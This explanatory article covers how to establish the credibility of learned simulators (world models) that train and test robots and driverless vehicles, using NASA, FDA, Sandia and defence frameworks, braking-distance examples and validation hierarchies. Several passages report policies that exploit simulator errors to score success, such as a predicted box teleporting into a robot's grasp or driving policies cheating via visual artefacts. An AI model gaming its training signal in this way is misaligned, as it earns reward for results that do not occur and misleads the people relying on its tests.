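# Establishing the credibility of learned simulators used to train and test safety-critical agents

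## What a learned simulator is and what makes a simulation credible

A learned simulator is a neural network that predicts how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. Engineers run it in place of the environment, and researchers usually call it a world model. Robotics laboratories and driverless-car companies use world models to train a policy (the decision rule, usually another neural network, that turns an agent's observations into actions) and to test a policy before it controls a real machine. Older simulators compute the environment's responses from equations that people wrote. Engineers who build aircraft, spacecraft and weapons have long had methods for deciding when to trust the results of these older simulators. They call the property they look for credibility, which NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines as the quality that elicits belief or trust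 in a simulation's results.

The idea of using an internal model to simulate future events goes back at least to the psychologist Kenneth Craik in 1943. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained controllers for video games inside a learned environment. Policies trained this way now control hardware heavy enough to injure someone.

In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) set out to train a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to grasp a box by its soft handle and lift it off a table. They recorded 16.5 hours of unstructured play on the real robot, pairing camera images with commands, and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter network to predict the images that follow a given set of commands. They then trained the policy entirely within those predictions. Early policies exploited errors in the network, a problem known as model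 exploitation. The hand moved into a lifting pose and the predicted box teleported into its grasp. The team ran those policies on the real robot, recorded the results, and retrained the network. They did this seven times. The final policy lifted the real box in eight out of ten trials.

Eight successes in ten lifts is a good research result but weak safety evidence, because the usual 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 44% to 97%. Before switching the robot on in a room with people, an engineer also needs to know what the arm does when a child reaches for the same box. Ten more lifts will not show this, and testing it with a real child would be unsafe. The engineer therefore has to rely on the simulator, and needs enough evidence to justify trusting its predictions for that robot in that room.

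### From recordings to rollouts

The Robotic World Model, which Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Robotic World Model*, built for the four-legged robot ANYmal D, is small enough to follow step by step. The raw material is a log. Fifty times a second it holds an observation of 45 numbers (the body's linear and angular velocity, the direction of gravity relative to the body, and the angle, speed and torque of each of 12 joints) and an action of 12 numbers, the positions that the joints should move to. From this log the network learns a conditional probability:

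p(next observation | observation, action)

A single observation leaves a lot out, such as whether a foot has just begun to slip, so Li and colleagues give the network the last 32 observations and actions. The network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each number in the next observation.

A predictor becomes a simulator when its output is fed back in as input. The program draws the next observation from the predicted distribution, the policy picks an action for it, the program adds both to the history, and the network predicts again. This process is called a rollout, and its length is the horizon. Small errors can grow during a rollout because each prediction depends on the one before. Li and colleagues therefore train the network on its own eight-step rollouts and penalise the error at every step. Policy training uses much longer rollouts, which Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned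 Simulator for Legged Robots*, puts at 100 steps, or two seconds of robot time, in 4,096 imagined environments at once. A reward function scores the predicted motion, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the score.

Li and colleagues pretrained their network on 6 million transitions from a physics simulator, so it starts out imitating that simulator and can inherit its mistakes. Amigo and colleagues recorded their data in the real world. Both groups call the result a world model, so readers can't tell from the name alone whether the data came from a simulator or the real world.

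### Four kinds of learned simulator

The Robotic World Model is a *state-prediction model*, which predicts quantities that engineers chose and can measure. An engineer can therefore compare a predicted knee torque with a real one. The simulation omits everything else. The 45 numbers for ANYmal include no camera images and no information about terrain or people.

A *latent model* compresses observations into a shorter list of learned features, then predicts how those features change. The Dreamer models made this approach popular for training policies. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a model need not turn its features back into pictures, provided they keep the information needed for the decision. A current example is H-JEPA, which AMI Labs released in October 2026. *世界模型* (2026), an overview in the Chinese science newspaper 科技日报,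 reports that H-JEPA raised the success rate of planning in simulated mazes from 18% to 73%. However, latent features have no units, so they are awkward to check against a measurement.

*Reconstructions of recorded scenes* start from one real place and let the agent move through it differently than in the recording. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes an engine of this type that turns real robots, rooms and interactions into simulations for training and evaluation. It comes from SceniX, a firm World Labs acquired in July 2026. Only part of such a simulator needs to be learned. The driver-assistance company comma.ai used a version that redraws a recorded image from a shifted camera position, using an estimate of each pixel's depth. comma.ai classes it as "classical" simulation. Its post *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) reports that the company usually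 kept the shift below four metres to limit visual artefacts, and that the rest of the scene is static, so a neighbouring driver does not react when the simulated car swerves.

*Generative video models* produce camera images frame by frame in response to actions. Waymo (2026) adapted Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (followed by Genie 4 in October 2026) into a driving simulator that generates matching camera and lidar data, including for events its cars have never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Waymo contrasts it with 3D Gaussian splats, a reconstruction technique whose images break down when the simulated route strays too far from the recorded one. A generative model can produce realistic images for such routes, but they may not be accurate. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) does not count a network that produces plausible video as a world model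 unless it also predicts how the future changes under the robot's actions.

The kinds overlap in practice. For example, the network behind the G1 humanoid compresses images, predicts in the compressed space, and decodes its predictions back into video.

### Training a policy and testing one

Most of these simulators can be used for both training and testing. A simulator that is good for one may not be good for the other, because the same error causes different problems in each.

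In training, a simulator's errors can teach the policy something false, though some are harmless. Because of the teleporting box, Amigo and colleagues needed seven rounds of extra recording and retraining, but it did no worse harm because trials on the real robot followed. Some distortions are deliberate. comma.ai gives its world model a stretch of the recorded future, so that the simulated drive bends back towards where the human driver ended up. This is useful for teaching a policy to recover from a drift out of its lane, but it would be a poor feature in a simulator meant to count how often the policy fails to recover.

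In testing, a simulator that understates a policy's performance can lead a developer to discard a sound policy. If it overstates performance, a dangerous policy can pass, and its next test may be on public roads. 爱范儿's *机器人运动会散场后，自变量给机器人建了一座虚拟训练场* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology outlet, describes one way a simulator can overstate performance. Robot recordings consist mostly of successful demonstrations, and in nearly all of them the gripper closes and the object comes up. The network can therefore learn to predict a lifted object whenever the gripper closes, so a policy that grabs empty air beside the cup is scored as a success.

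Researchers already use tests in simulation to decide which policies to run on hardware. *World-Gymnast* (2026), which trains robot policies inside a world model, first evaluates each finished policy in a learned simulator, partly to make sure it is safe to try on a real robot. Using the same simulator for training and testing adds a further problem, because a policy that learned to exploit a fault in the simulator will encounter the same fault during testing.

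The company comma.ai trained the driving policy in *openpilot 0.11* (2026), its driver-assistance software, on video and driving plans generated by a world model, then shipped it to customers, who use it on the road. The company believes this is the first robotics agent with fully simulated training of this sort to reach real users.

### The vocabulary, with one car braking

NASA's standard defines most of the terms that engineers use to argue about such cases, and a very small simulation is enough to show them at work. A driverless shuttle travels at speed v. Its brakes respond after a delay t, and the tyres then grip the road with a friction coefficient μ. With g for gravity, the stopping distance is

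d = v·t + v² / (2μg)

At 50 km/h, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and μ = 0.8 for dry asphalt, d is 15.1 metres. The formula assumes a flat, straight road and constant friction until the shuttle stops. These assumptions form what NASA calls the conceptual model.

**Verification** determines how closely the simulation meets the specifications set out in its conceptual and mathematical models. Suppose the program steps through time instead of using the formula, and at each step moves the shuttle forward at its current speed and then reduces the speed. It overshoots the exact answer by about 0.7 metres with steps of 0.1 seconds and by 7 centimetres with steps of 0.01 seconds. An engineer can find this error without using a real shuttle.

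**Validation** determines how accurately the simulation represents the real world for its intended use. It requires measurements of the real shuttle on a test track. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, explains how validation differs from verification using a program that should add two numbers. Verification means checking that the program adds them, and validation means checking that the sum is correct. How much an error matters depends on the intended use. If the real shuttle stops in 16.0 metres on average, an error of 0.9 metres hardly matters for planning a timetable but matters a great deal for deciding whether the shuttle can stop short of a crossing.

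The track measurements are the **referent**, meaning the data, knowledge or theory against which engineers compare the simulation's results. NASA also accepts a similar system or a more faithful simulation as a referent, but its similarity to the real system is then also in question.

**Calibration** means adjusting parameters to improve agreement with a referent. Either lowering μ from 0.80 to 0.744 or lengthening the brake delay to 0.267 seconds brings the prediction to 16.0 metres. The two versions agree to within a centimetre at 50 km/h but differ by about 1.8 metres at 100 km/h. Agreement produced by tuning is therefore no evidence that the simulation is right, and validation needs measurements that were not used in the fit.

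It also needs a boundary. NASA's **domain of validation** is the region of inputs over which the simulation's responses compare favourably with the referent. Here it might be dry asphalt between 30 and 60 km/h. The program still runs outside that domain. Given μ = 0.1, for ice, it returns 101 metres, and nothing in the output shows that the input is outside the domain.

Even inside the domain, repeated stops differ. Part of the scatter is **aleatory uncertainty**, inherent variation in the physical system, such as small differences in grip from one stop to the next. Further study can't remove it without a change to the shuttle or how it operates. **Epistemic uncertainty** is lack of knowledge. If nobody has measured the friction on a particular street, the stopping distance there is uncertain for lack of data that could be collected in an afternoon. The doubt over friction or brake delay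 is also epistemic, and one set of stops at 100 km/h would largely settle it.

The US Department of Defense defines **accreditation** as the official certification that a simulation is acceptable for a specific purpose (DoD, 2024). NASA's standard doesn't define the term, and its nearest equivalents are "accepted use" and "permissible use". A transport authority might accredit the braking program for setting the shuttle's speed limit on dry streets. If the operator later wants to use it for winter service, DOT&E's rule for military simulations would require a new accreditation, although the earlier paperwork can shorten the process.

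### Derived from equations, inferred from data

Everything in the braking example depends on being able to inspect the model. An engineer can identify the friction coefficient μ, measure it with an instrument, and argue about whether it stays constant. When the prediction is wrong, there are only a few possible causes to check. By Singh's count, the released version of the Robotic World Model has 1,995,569 parameters, none of which is a friction coefficient.

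NASA's terms are harder to apply to a learned simulator. Engineers can verify the code that trains a network, but they have no specification of the robot's physics against which to check the trained weights. Training in effect calibrates every parameter at once, so a close match to the training data deserves about as much credit as the 16.0 metres did after tuning. Credibility therefore depends mostly on validation, over a domain that is hard to define when the inputs are camera images rather than a speed and a friction value. Zou (2026), in *What Today's “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, adds that the operating assumptions, uncertainty bounds and safety constraints on which a safety argument depends are often outside the learned model.

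Simulators built from hand-written equations also have errors. Amigo and colleagues give three examples of things that physics simulators reproduce poorly, or at least not faithfully enough to train a robot from camera images: a bag of gravel, a drinks can that buckles as a hand pulls its tab, and a T-shirt that needs folding. comma.ai's older simulator could show only small changes in speed, and policies trained in it did not reliably settle at a sensible pace on the highway. The company credits its learned simulator with improving this. Those policies also learned to cheat by using the old simulator's visual artefacts, so hand-written simulators can be exploited too. In *World-Gymnast*, policies trained in the world model beat policies trained in a conventional software simulator on three of four real-robot tasks.

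The comparison does not always favour the network. Li and colleagues report the same real-world tracking score, 0.90, for their policy and for one trained in a physics simulator, but concede that well-tuned training in a high-fidelity simulator still performs better overall. The two kinds of simulator also overlap. Singh notes that conventional simulators of the ANYmal robot already contain a learned model of its actuators, because the motor equations were not good enough.

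The case for learning a simulator from data is strongest where no one has good equations, such as for how a room looks through a robot's camera at dusk, how cloth gives under a finger, or whether a pedestrian who has seen a shuttle will wait. A programmer can write a rule for the pedestrian, and anyone who reads it can see that it is crude. A network trained on observations of thousands of pedestrians may well predict better, but an engineer can't judge it by reading it and has to compare its predictions with how real pedestrians behave before relying on it.

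## How engineers decide how much evidence a simulation needs

Engineers require more evidence for a simulation when it has more influence on a decision and when a wrong decision could do more harm. Those who build spacecraft, medical devices and weapons all follow versions of this principle. For example, if simulated pedestrians behave oddly in a study of where to put bus stops, a planner may have to redraw a map. The same error could kill someone if the simulation helps persuade a city that a driverless shuttle can share a street with children.

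*[In]Credible Models* (2024), a paper on simulations that governments use to make policy, separates the risk of relying on a bad simulation (the model user's risk) from the risk of having a good one rejected (the model builder's risk). In one of its cases, officials trusted a fishery model that overstated how fast cod reproduce, and the overfishing that followed nearly destroyed the North Atlantic stock. Because evidence is expensive to gather, an organisation can rank its simulations by risk and spend most of its effort where misplaced trust would do the most damage.

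### How NASA came to write a standard

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on re-entry on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck the left wing during launch. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with a program called Crater. They were using it far outside its domain of validation, because its calibration data came from debris hundreds of times smaller than the foam.

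The accident board told NASA to develop and validate physics-based models of debris damage. *The NASA Standard for Models and Simulations* (Zang, 2010), written by the chair of the standard's working group, recounts what followed. A NASA team that drew wider lessons from the board's report asked for one standard covering all the agency's simulations. Another group, which reviewed the return to flight, found that NASA had built five classes of debris model without enough attention to how the uncertainty in one compounds the uncertainty in the next. It concluded that "experience and instinct are poor substitutes for careful analysis of uncertainty".

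NASA issued the permanent standard in July 2008, over the objections of five of its ten centres. They complained of unclear scope, heavy paperwork and the use of any grading scale, but the chief engineer insisted on the scale. Lockheed Martin estimated that compliance would add 1% to the cost of its simulation projects, although it already had unusually mature procedures. According to Zang, the centres were very reluctant to follow the standard themselves, though quite willing to impose it on contractors. The standard remains optional unless a programme formally adopts it.

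### Influence and consequence

Under the current edition, NASA-STD-7009B, a project first records the intended use of the simulation, including the decision that the results will inform. It then rates *consequence* and *influence* on five-point scales. Consequence is what could follow from a wrong decision, and its top level, catastrophic, includes death and permanent disability. Influence is how much the decision depends on the simulation, given what other information exists. It is negligible when there is ample test data from the real system in its real environment, and controlling when there is no other information. The project then combines the two ratings in a matrix.

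| Influence of the simulation | Negligible consequence | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | green | yellow | red | red | red |
| Significant | green | yellow | yellow | red | red |
| Moderate | green | yellow | yellow | yellow | red |
| Minor | green | green | green | yellow | yellow |
| Negligible | green | green | green | green | yellow |

Simulations in the red boxes are clear candidates for meeting every requirement in the standard. For those in yellow boxes, the project's managers and NASA's technical authority decide together whether to apply the requirements. Those in green boxes have no pressing need to meet them. A project can move its simulation down a column by testing the real system more, because the decision then depends less on the simulation. But the column for catastrophic consequences has no green box. The bottom box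 of that column was green in the matrix Zang presented in 2010, so NASA has since become stricter about simulations that play even a small part in a life-or-death decision.

### Eleven factors, graded from 0 to 4

NASA holds that nobody can assess credibility directly, so its engineers grade eleven things that contribute to it. Five concern how a team built the simulation:

- **Data pedigree:** whether the team can trace the data behind the simulation to their source, and how accurate those data are.
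- **Verification:** whether the team's checks covered the whole program and found its numerical errors acceptably small.
- **Validation:** how well the comparisons came out, how much of the system's operating range they cover, and how close the referent is to the real system.
- **Development review:** who examined the work, how formally, and how independent they were.
- **Development management:** how well the team controlled its procedures, versions and products.

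The other six concern one particular use:

- **Use assessment:** whether the proposed use falls within the uses that the developers allowed, and how much it resembles earlier successful ones.
- **Input pedigree:** whether the analyst can trace the data fed into this run, such as the friction of a given street.
- **Uncertainty characterization:** whether the analyst has identified the sources of uncertainty and carried them through to the result.
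- **Results robustness:** how well the analyst knows which inputs the answer is sensitive to.
- **Review of the use** and **management of the use:** the same questions as for development, asked about this analysis.

Earlier editions covered building and using simulations in one assessment. NASA separated the two in 2024 because some teams only build simulations and others only run them.

Each factor gets a level from 0, for insufficient evidence, to 4. A level usually has several conditions, and a simulation that misses one of them gets the level below. For the braking program of the previous section, the validation levels would be roughly as follows. Level 1 requires a sound conceptual model, with the question clearly stated and the assumptions suited to it. For level 2, the program's predictions must agree with measurements on a similar shuttle for at least some of the important outputs.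 For level 3, they must agree on every important output with measurements on this shuttle, taken in a representative setting, such as a test track, across most of the conditions it will meet. For level 4, they must agree on all outputs with measurements taken on the shuttle's own route over the full range of conditions. At levels 2 to 4, a more faithful simulation can replace the measurements if it has itself reached that level.

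For results robustness, level 3 requires the analyst to have measured the effect of "many" inputs, which NASA puts at 20% to 50% of them, and level 4 requires the analyst to have measured the effect of more than half. The top level for review requires independent reviewers to reproduce the outcomes themselves.

Each project records its own *thresholds*, the levels it wants for each factor, and its criteria for an acceptable match with reality. NASA does not set a pass mark. A team that overrates its simulator could set low thresholds, but the technical authority is accountable for the outcome, and the decision maker sees the thresholds beside the grades.

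### What reaches the decision maker

Under the standard, NASA requires a report of simulation results to include the best estimate and its uncertainty, the grades and how far they are from the thresholds, any caveats, and the risks of accepting the result. The caveats include broken assumptions, unexplained error messages and known defects, each with at least a rough idea of how much it matters. The report also covers the qualifications of the people who built and ran the simulation.

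If an analyst runs a simulation outside its domain of validation, the results must carry a placard, a warning that states which limit the analyst exceeded, by how much, and with what likely effect. The braking program's result of 101 metres for ice would need a placard.

An analyst who has no estimate of uncertainty may say so. Zang observes that engineers are most reluctant to do this. Lockheed Martin could not see how to produce an uncertainty statement within its existing procedures, a concern common among NASA's centres and contractors. Even an embarrassing answer is useful, because a manager who reads "no estimate available" knows to ask for more tests.

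### Medical devices, nuclear weapons and defence

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers adapted several of NASA's ideas for ASME V&V 40, its 2018 standard on simulations of medical devices (NASA, 2026). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then built on V&V 40 in its guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). In slides of the same title, the FDA scientist Pathmanathan (2024) describes the guidance's nine steps. The manufacturer first states a *question of interest* about the real world, such as whether an implant will resist fatigue fracture under the worst expected load. It then states the *context of use*, meaning what the simulation will contribute to the answer and what bench, animal or clinical evidence will accompany it. Third, it assesses model risk, which combines the simulation's influence on the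 decision with the consequence of a wrong decision.

After that, the method differs from NASA's because the manufacturer writes its own scale for each factor and picks a target on it to suit the risk. For the number of specimens in a bench test, the scale might run from one sample, through several, to enough for statistical analysis. Before doing the work, the manufacturer argues that the planned evidence would be sufficient, and the FDA recommends submitting the plan for comment. Afterwards, the manufacturer argues the case again using the results. A custom scale fits the problem better than NASA's fixed levels, but one company's "3" can't be compared with another's.

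This guidance gives little help to a manufacturer with a learned simulator. The FDA applies it to models built on physics, mechanisms or other first principles, and Pathmanathan lists standalone statistical and data-driven models as out of scope. If a hybrid model combines physics with a neural network, only the first-principles parts are in scope. The FDA has proposed a similar approach for AI models that support decisions about drugs. The first three steps in its January 2025 draft guidance are again the question of interest, the context of use and the model risk. The Digital Medicine Society summarises model risk in that draft as a combination of model influence and decision consequence, as for devices.

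Sandia National Laboratories, which helps maintain the US nuclear arsenal, developed its own grading scale. *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for computational modeling and simulation* (Pilch, Oberkampf and Trucano, 2007) presents the scale, which was written for simulations that solve partial differential equations numerically. It covers six elements: geometric fidelity, physics fidelity, code verification, numerical accuracy, validation, and uncertainty and sensitivity analysis. Each has four levels of maturity. At least one of these elements does not apply to a learned simulator, because it has no equations whose numerical solution an engineer could refine.

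According to Zang, Sandia's scale measures how rigorous a team can be in ideal circumstances, while NASA's measures how rigorous it was in producing today's results. Sandia's own staff tie their scale more closely to decisions. Swiler and Knupp (2010), in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM)*, set target levels according to the intended application and use the gaps to decide where to spend money. Hills, Witkowski and colleagues (2013), in *Development of a fourth generation predictive capability maturity model*, call the scale an expert elicitation tool, meaning that its grades are people's judgements.

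US defence practice puts more weight on who signs off on a simulation. The Department of Defense's standard for documenting this work, MIL-STD-3022 (2012), provides templates for four documents: an accreditation plan, a verification and validation plan, a report on the results, and an accreditation report. The templates apply to every simulation the department develops, uses or manages. For simulations used in operational tests, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) also expects a rigorous comparison of live data with simulated output, and a written explanation from anyone who can't provide that comparison.

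*[In]Credible Models* describes the US Coast Guard's seven-step procedure for accrediting a simulation. Staff first ask whether simulation suits the problem, then document the model and set the criteria for accepting it. They select an accreditor, whose plan must be approved by a higher authority. This authority, who is more senior for riskier or more important uses, then accredits the simulation, in full or with limits. The last step sets thresholds for later modifications, and a change that exceeds them restarts the process. Restarting would be a burden for developers of learned simulators, who retrain them often. Each of the seven retraining rounds behind the G1 humanoid's box-lifting policy changed every prediction the network could make, and a strict authority would treat the result of each round as a new simulator.

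### What NASA asks of machine-learned models

NASA-HDBK-7009B, a handbook NASA approved in February 2026, discusses surrogate models, which approximate a slower simulation or a set of measurements. Under the handbook, a machine-learned surrogate that supports a critical decision gets the same credibility and risk evaluations as any other model. A surrogate of a simulation, such as the pretrained Robotic World Model, also inherits all of that simulation's assumptions and limits.

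According to the handbook's section on AI, the standard suits AI that predicts how a real system will respond. It suits chatbots, transcription tools and image or video generators less well when they merely support the work. The standard therefore suits a video model that simulates a street, because the model is used to predict what will happen there.

For models inside the boundary, NASA wants validation data that are independent of the training data. This is hard with driving logs because two clips from the same drive share the weather, the traffic and often the same parked cars, so putting one in each set does not make the sets independent. Where applicable, NASA also suggests evidence that the data include off-nominal circumstances (faults, near misses and other abnormal events), that the developers have looked for coincidental patterns, and that the data are not so clean that the model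 fails on noisy real inputs. A robot log made up almost entirely of successful grasps would not include enough off-nominal circumstances.

Measured prediction errors are a better guide to a large network's credibility than confidence in its parameters. The handbook suggests showing that there is enough training data to fit every parameter to the confidence the application needs. No amount of analysis would determine every parameter of a network like the G1 humanoid's, but large networks can predict well without this.

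Secrecy about training data is a more basic obstacle. Even developers of "open" models often release only the weights, so an engineer can inspect and modify the network but can't see the data it was trained on. NASA warns that this may make evaluation "difficult or impossible". A company that builds its simulator on someone else's video model faces the same problem.

### One driving simulator, two decisions

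Imagine a company that runs driverless shuttles in one town. It bought a general video model and trained it further on 8,000 hours of its own recordings to predict camera images in response to steering and braking. The model's supplier named the sources of its footage but won't release the footage itself. The company compared the simulator with real runs of its previous driving software on a test track in dry daylight. Stopping distances and gaps to other vehicles agreed within limits the company had set beforehand.

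The first decision is which of two new software versions to test on the track for the next month. The wrong choice would waste a few weeks, which is a moderate consequence. Neither version has driven a real shuttle, but the company has ample data from their predecessor, so the simulation's influence is significant and the decision falls in a yellow box of the matrix. The second decision is whether to put the chosen version on public streets with no safety driver. By then it has driven a few hundred kilometres there under supervision, which lowers the simulation's influence to moderate. This decision falls in a red box because a wrong choice could kill someone.

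For the first decision, the company sets a threshold of 2 for validation and 1 for every other factor. For the second, it sets a threshold of 3 for every factor. These thresholds are illustrative, since NASA doesn't prescribe any.

| Factor | Choosing a version | Approving release | Obstacle to level 3 for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data pedigree | 1 | 1 | Nobody can trace the supplier's footage |
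| Verification | 1 | 1 | Tests cover the code, but the weights have no specification |
| Validation | 2 | 2 | No comparisons in rain, at night or with pedestrians |
| Development review | 2 | 2 | Only colleagues have reviewed the work |
| Development management | 3 | 3 | None |
| Use assessment | 4 | 1 | First use of the simulator to approve a release |
| Input pedigree | 3 | 1 | Engineers made up the dangerous scenes |
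| Uncertainty characterization | 1 | 1 | No figure for the network's own error |
| Results robustness | 2 | 2 | Engineers varied only 5 of 30 scene settings |
| Review of the use | 1 | 2 | No independent reviewer |
| Management of the use | 3 | 3 | None |

The simulator meets every threshold for choosing a version. For release it falls short on nine factors out of eleven.

The ratings for use assessment and input pedigree drop sharply, although the simulator has not changed. The company has compared software versions in dry daylight many times, starting each run from a recorded scene. To approve a release, it has to know what the shuttle does when a child runs out from behind a parked van. It has no recording of this event, so its engineers composed the scene by hand.

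The low grade for uncertainty is acceptable for the first decision because the company tests both versions in the same simulator, and an error that raises both scores equally doesn't change their ranking. This reasoning fails if one version trained in the simulator and learned to exploit its faults, so the company should check for that before trusting even the ranking.

A strict assessor could dispute the 2 for validation. NASA allows no level above 1 until the conceptual model has passed its own check, and a learned simulator has no equations to check. The table assumes that the assessor will instead accept a written account of what the network receives, what it predicts, how much history it uses and what it leaves out. If the assessor rejects that account, the grade is 0 and the simulator fails even for the first decision. The robustness grade also depends on the choice to count only the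 settings that an engineer can adjust, because nobody could report the effect of more than a billion weights one by one.

With more money and time, the company could close some of the gaps. It could hire independent reviewers, vary more settings, run trials in rain and darkness, and build its tests up from single components to the whole vehicle. It could also replace the supplier's model with one whose training data it can examine. The gaps in verification and uncertainty are harder to close, because the company would first need a specification for what the weights should do and a defensible estimate of how wrong they might be. Driving the real shuttle much further under supervision would lower the simulation's influence and turn the box yellow, but not green.

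### Rigour and accuracy

Following every procedure doesn't guarantee that a simulator will give correct answers, and a careless team may get them by luck. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory raised a version of this objection soon after the standard appeared. Zang records that they thought the factors gave excellent coverage but strongly preferred to review numerical results rather than translate them into qualitative levels. Unmeel Mehta, a member of the standard's working group, later took the argument further with colleagues. *[In]Credible Models* reports their view that accuracy, expressed in terms of uncertainty, quantifies a simulation's credibility.

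The 2008 standard already acknowledged part of this, stating in a passage Zang quotes that the scale "does not purport to measure credibility". The scale assesses the results and the rigour behind them against factors that affect credibility, but the decision maker still has to judge whether the results are credible. It is based on the premise that more rigorous work generally deserves more belief, all else being equal, including the estimated uncertainty. Zang compares the scale to a risk matrix, which gives people a common way to discuss a risk without settling what to do about it.

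Accuracy enters NASA's assessment in two ways: the decision maker sees the estimate and its uncertainty, and no simulation rises above level 1 for validation without a favourable comparison. However, the project decides what counts as favourable, and NASA's minimum requirement is only that the uncertainty intervals of the simulation and the referent overlap to some extent. Suppose a simulator predicts that a shuttle will stop in 15 metres, give or take 5, and the track measurements give 19 metres, give or take half a metre. The intervals overlap, so the comparison meets the minimum, although the real shuttle stops four metres beyond the prediction, possibly on a pedestrian crossing. A less precise prediction has a wider interval and so passes more easily. The safeguard against such errors is the project's own criterion for an acceptable error, which a reviewer should read before any of the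 grades.

The premise is also weaker for learned simulators, because much of the rigour goes into managing data and training runs, which gives less assurance about what the network will predict on an unfamiliar street. The imaginary company's only two 3s in the release column are for management. In 2008 NASA required projects to combine the factors into one overall score, and the average of the release column would be 1.7. NASA now advises against combining them, so the person who approves the release has to be shown the 1 for uncertainty.

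## Validation from single components up to the whole system

Engineers often have to predict how a system will behave in conditions where they can't test it, such as a crash and fire involving a lorry that carries a live nuclear weapon. They usually start by comparing the simulation with experiments on the system's parts, then work up through larger and larger assemblies. Engineers call this arrangement of experiments a validation hierarchy.

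The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) adopted the method in 1998 in G-077, its guide to simulations of fluid flow. G-077 was the first standards document on verification and validation from any engineering society. In 2006, an ASME committee approved a counterpart for solid structures, V&V 10, which ASME (2026) now calls VVUQ 10. *Validation Methodology in Computational Fluid Dynamics* (Oberkampf and Trucano, 2000) explains the AIAA's version in detail. Oberkampf and Trucano both later helped to write ASME's version.

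### The four tiers

The NPARC Alliance's *Validation Assessment* illustrates the tiers with the air inlet of a supersonic aircraft. The bottom tier consists of *unit problems*, each of which isolates one piece of difficult physics in a simple shape, such as turbulent air flowing over a flat plate. Experimenters build precise, special-purpose hardware that looks nothing like an engine. They measure every important input to the simulation, estimate the error in each measurement and, if they can, repeat the experiment at another laboratory to expose systematic errors.

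*Benchmark cases* combine two or three kinds of physics in simplified hardware. For the inlet, a shock wave might strike the slow layer of air next to a wall. Experimenters still measure most of the inputs and estimate most of the errors. *Subsystem cases* use real components, such as the duct that slows the air on its way to the engine, and experimenters may measure only the most important inputs. The top tier tests the *complete system* in realistic conditions. Engineers put the whole inlet in a wind tunnel and record mainly its performance. According to Oberkampf and Trucano, test teams at this tier generally don't analyze measurement uncertainty.

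Data grow scarcer as validation approaches the whole system, partly because full-scale tests need expensive facilities and run to tight schedules. Their sponsors also want to know whether the product works or beats a rival design, so the teams measure performance without recording inputs that a modeller would need. Safety concerns and international treaties rule out some tests entirely.

*An Overview of the ASME Guide for Verification and Validation* (Schwer, 2006), whose author chaired the ASME committee, notes that engineers build models to predict cases for which they will never have data. They may, for example, have to use agreement on a flat plate to justify a prediction about an aircraft. They therefore agree in advance on a plan that lists the experiments, the outputs to compare and the accuracy required. If the simulation passes, they may use it for predictions beyond those experiments.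 Schwer argues that the tests support the model's assumptions and equations, and the program uses the same equations for the untested case. Experimenters should also withhold their results until the modellers have made their predictions, because people who have seen the results tend to tune their models to match.

The argument is weakest where the parts affect one another. Shaw, Luckring and colleagues (2023) warn in *Exploitation of a Validation Hierarchy for Modeling and Simulation* that engineers commonly underestimate uncertainty about the form of the model, particularly about how subsystems interact, although it is a dominant part of the total uncertainty at the top tier. Accurate tyre and suspension models can still give a wrong stopping distance if the simulation passes the wrong load between them.

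### A hierarchy for a driving simulator

For the driverless shuttle of the previous sections, a hierarchy might look like this:

| Part of the simulator | Tier | Experiment | Outputs to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyre and brake | Unit problem | One tyre on a rotating drum, one brake on a bench | Grip on dry, wet and icy surfaces; delay between command and braking force |
| Vehicle dynamics | Benchmark, then subsystem | A loaded trailer with the shuttle's axle, then the shuttle on an empty track | Stopping distance, path through a bend |
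| Sensors | Subsystem | A parked shuttle facing dummies at surveyed distances, in sun, rain and darkness | Distance at which the software recognises a person; missed objects |
| Other road users | Subsystem | Fixed cameras at pedestrian crossings | Share of people who wait; gaps they accept; response to a slowing vehicle |
| Whole drive | Complete system | Supervised drives on the route, repeated in simulation | Closest approach to people and vehicles; hard braking |

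Foretellix, which sells tools for testing driverless cars, divides the problem similarly in *A Unified Approach to Simulation Trustworthiness in AV Development*. It treats the sensors and the vehicle model as subsystems, with separate checks for tyre contact and the powertrain. It assesses other road users at the level of the whole system, for example by checking whether cut-ins and near misses happen about as often in simulation as in recorded traffic. Foretellix proposes this method but publishes no measurements with it.

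The row for other road users is the hardest to fill. An experimenter can set the load on a tyre but not how hurried a pedestrian is, and there is no obvious unit problem for the decision to cross. The interactions are also strongest here. The pedestrian reacts to how the shuttle slows, and the shuttle slows according to how its camera detects the pedestrian.

Even a modest hierarchy takes a lot of bookkeeping. Shaw and colleagues reduce it by having experts start at the top and rank each element by its influence on the output that matters. If an element has little influence, the team can skip everything beneath it. In *Validation Hierarchy and Building a Credibility Case Using Validation Suites*, Joanne Budzien of Los Alamos National Laboratory finds that the hierarchy works well as an organising principle, but that its details quickly become overwhelming in practice. Her group is therefore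 building sets of stored comparisons that an analyst can rerun after changing one line, such as the choice of copper model. This would suit a simulator that its developers retrain often. But if they keep choosing the version that scores best on the same stored measurements, those measurements gradually stop being independent evidence.

### Errors that cancel

A company that skips the lower tiers and compares only whole drives can miss errors in the simulator, because two errors can offset each other. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of the shuttle at 50 km/h, and the company compares the simulated and real gaps between them once the shuttle has stopped. The real friction coefficient is 0.80, but the simulator uses 0.95, so the simulated shuttle's braking distance is 1.9 metres too short. The simulated camera also detects the pedestrian 0.14 seconds too late, during which the shuttle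 travels an extra 1.9 metres. The simulated gap therefore matches the real one to within a centimetre, even though both components are wrong.

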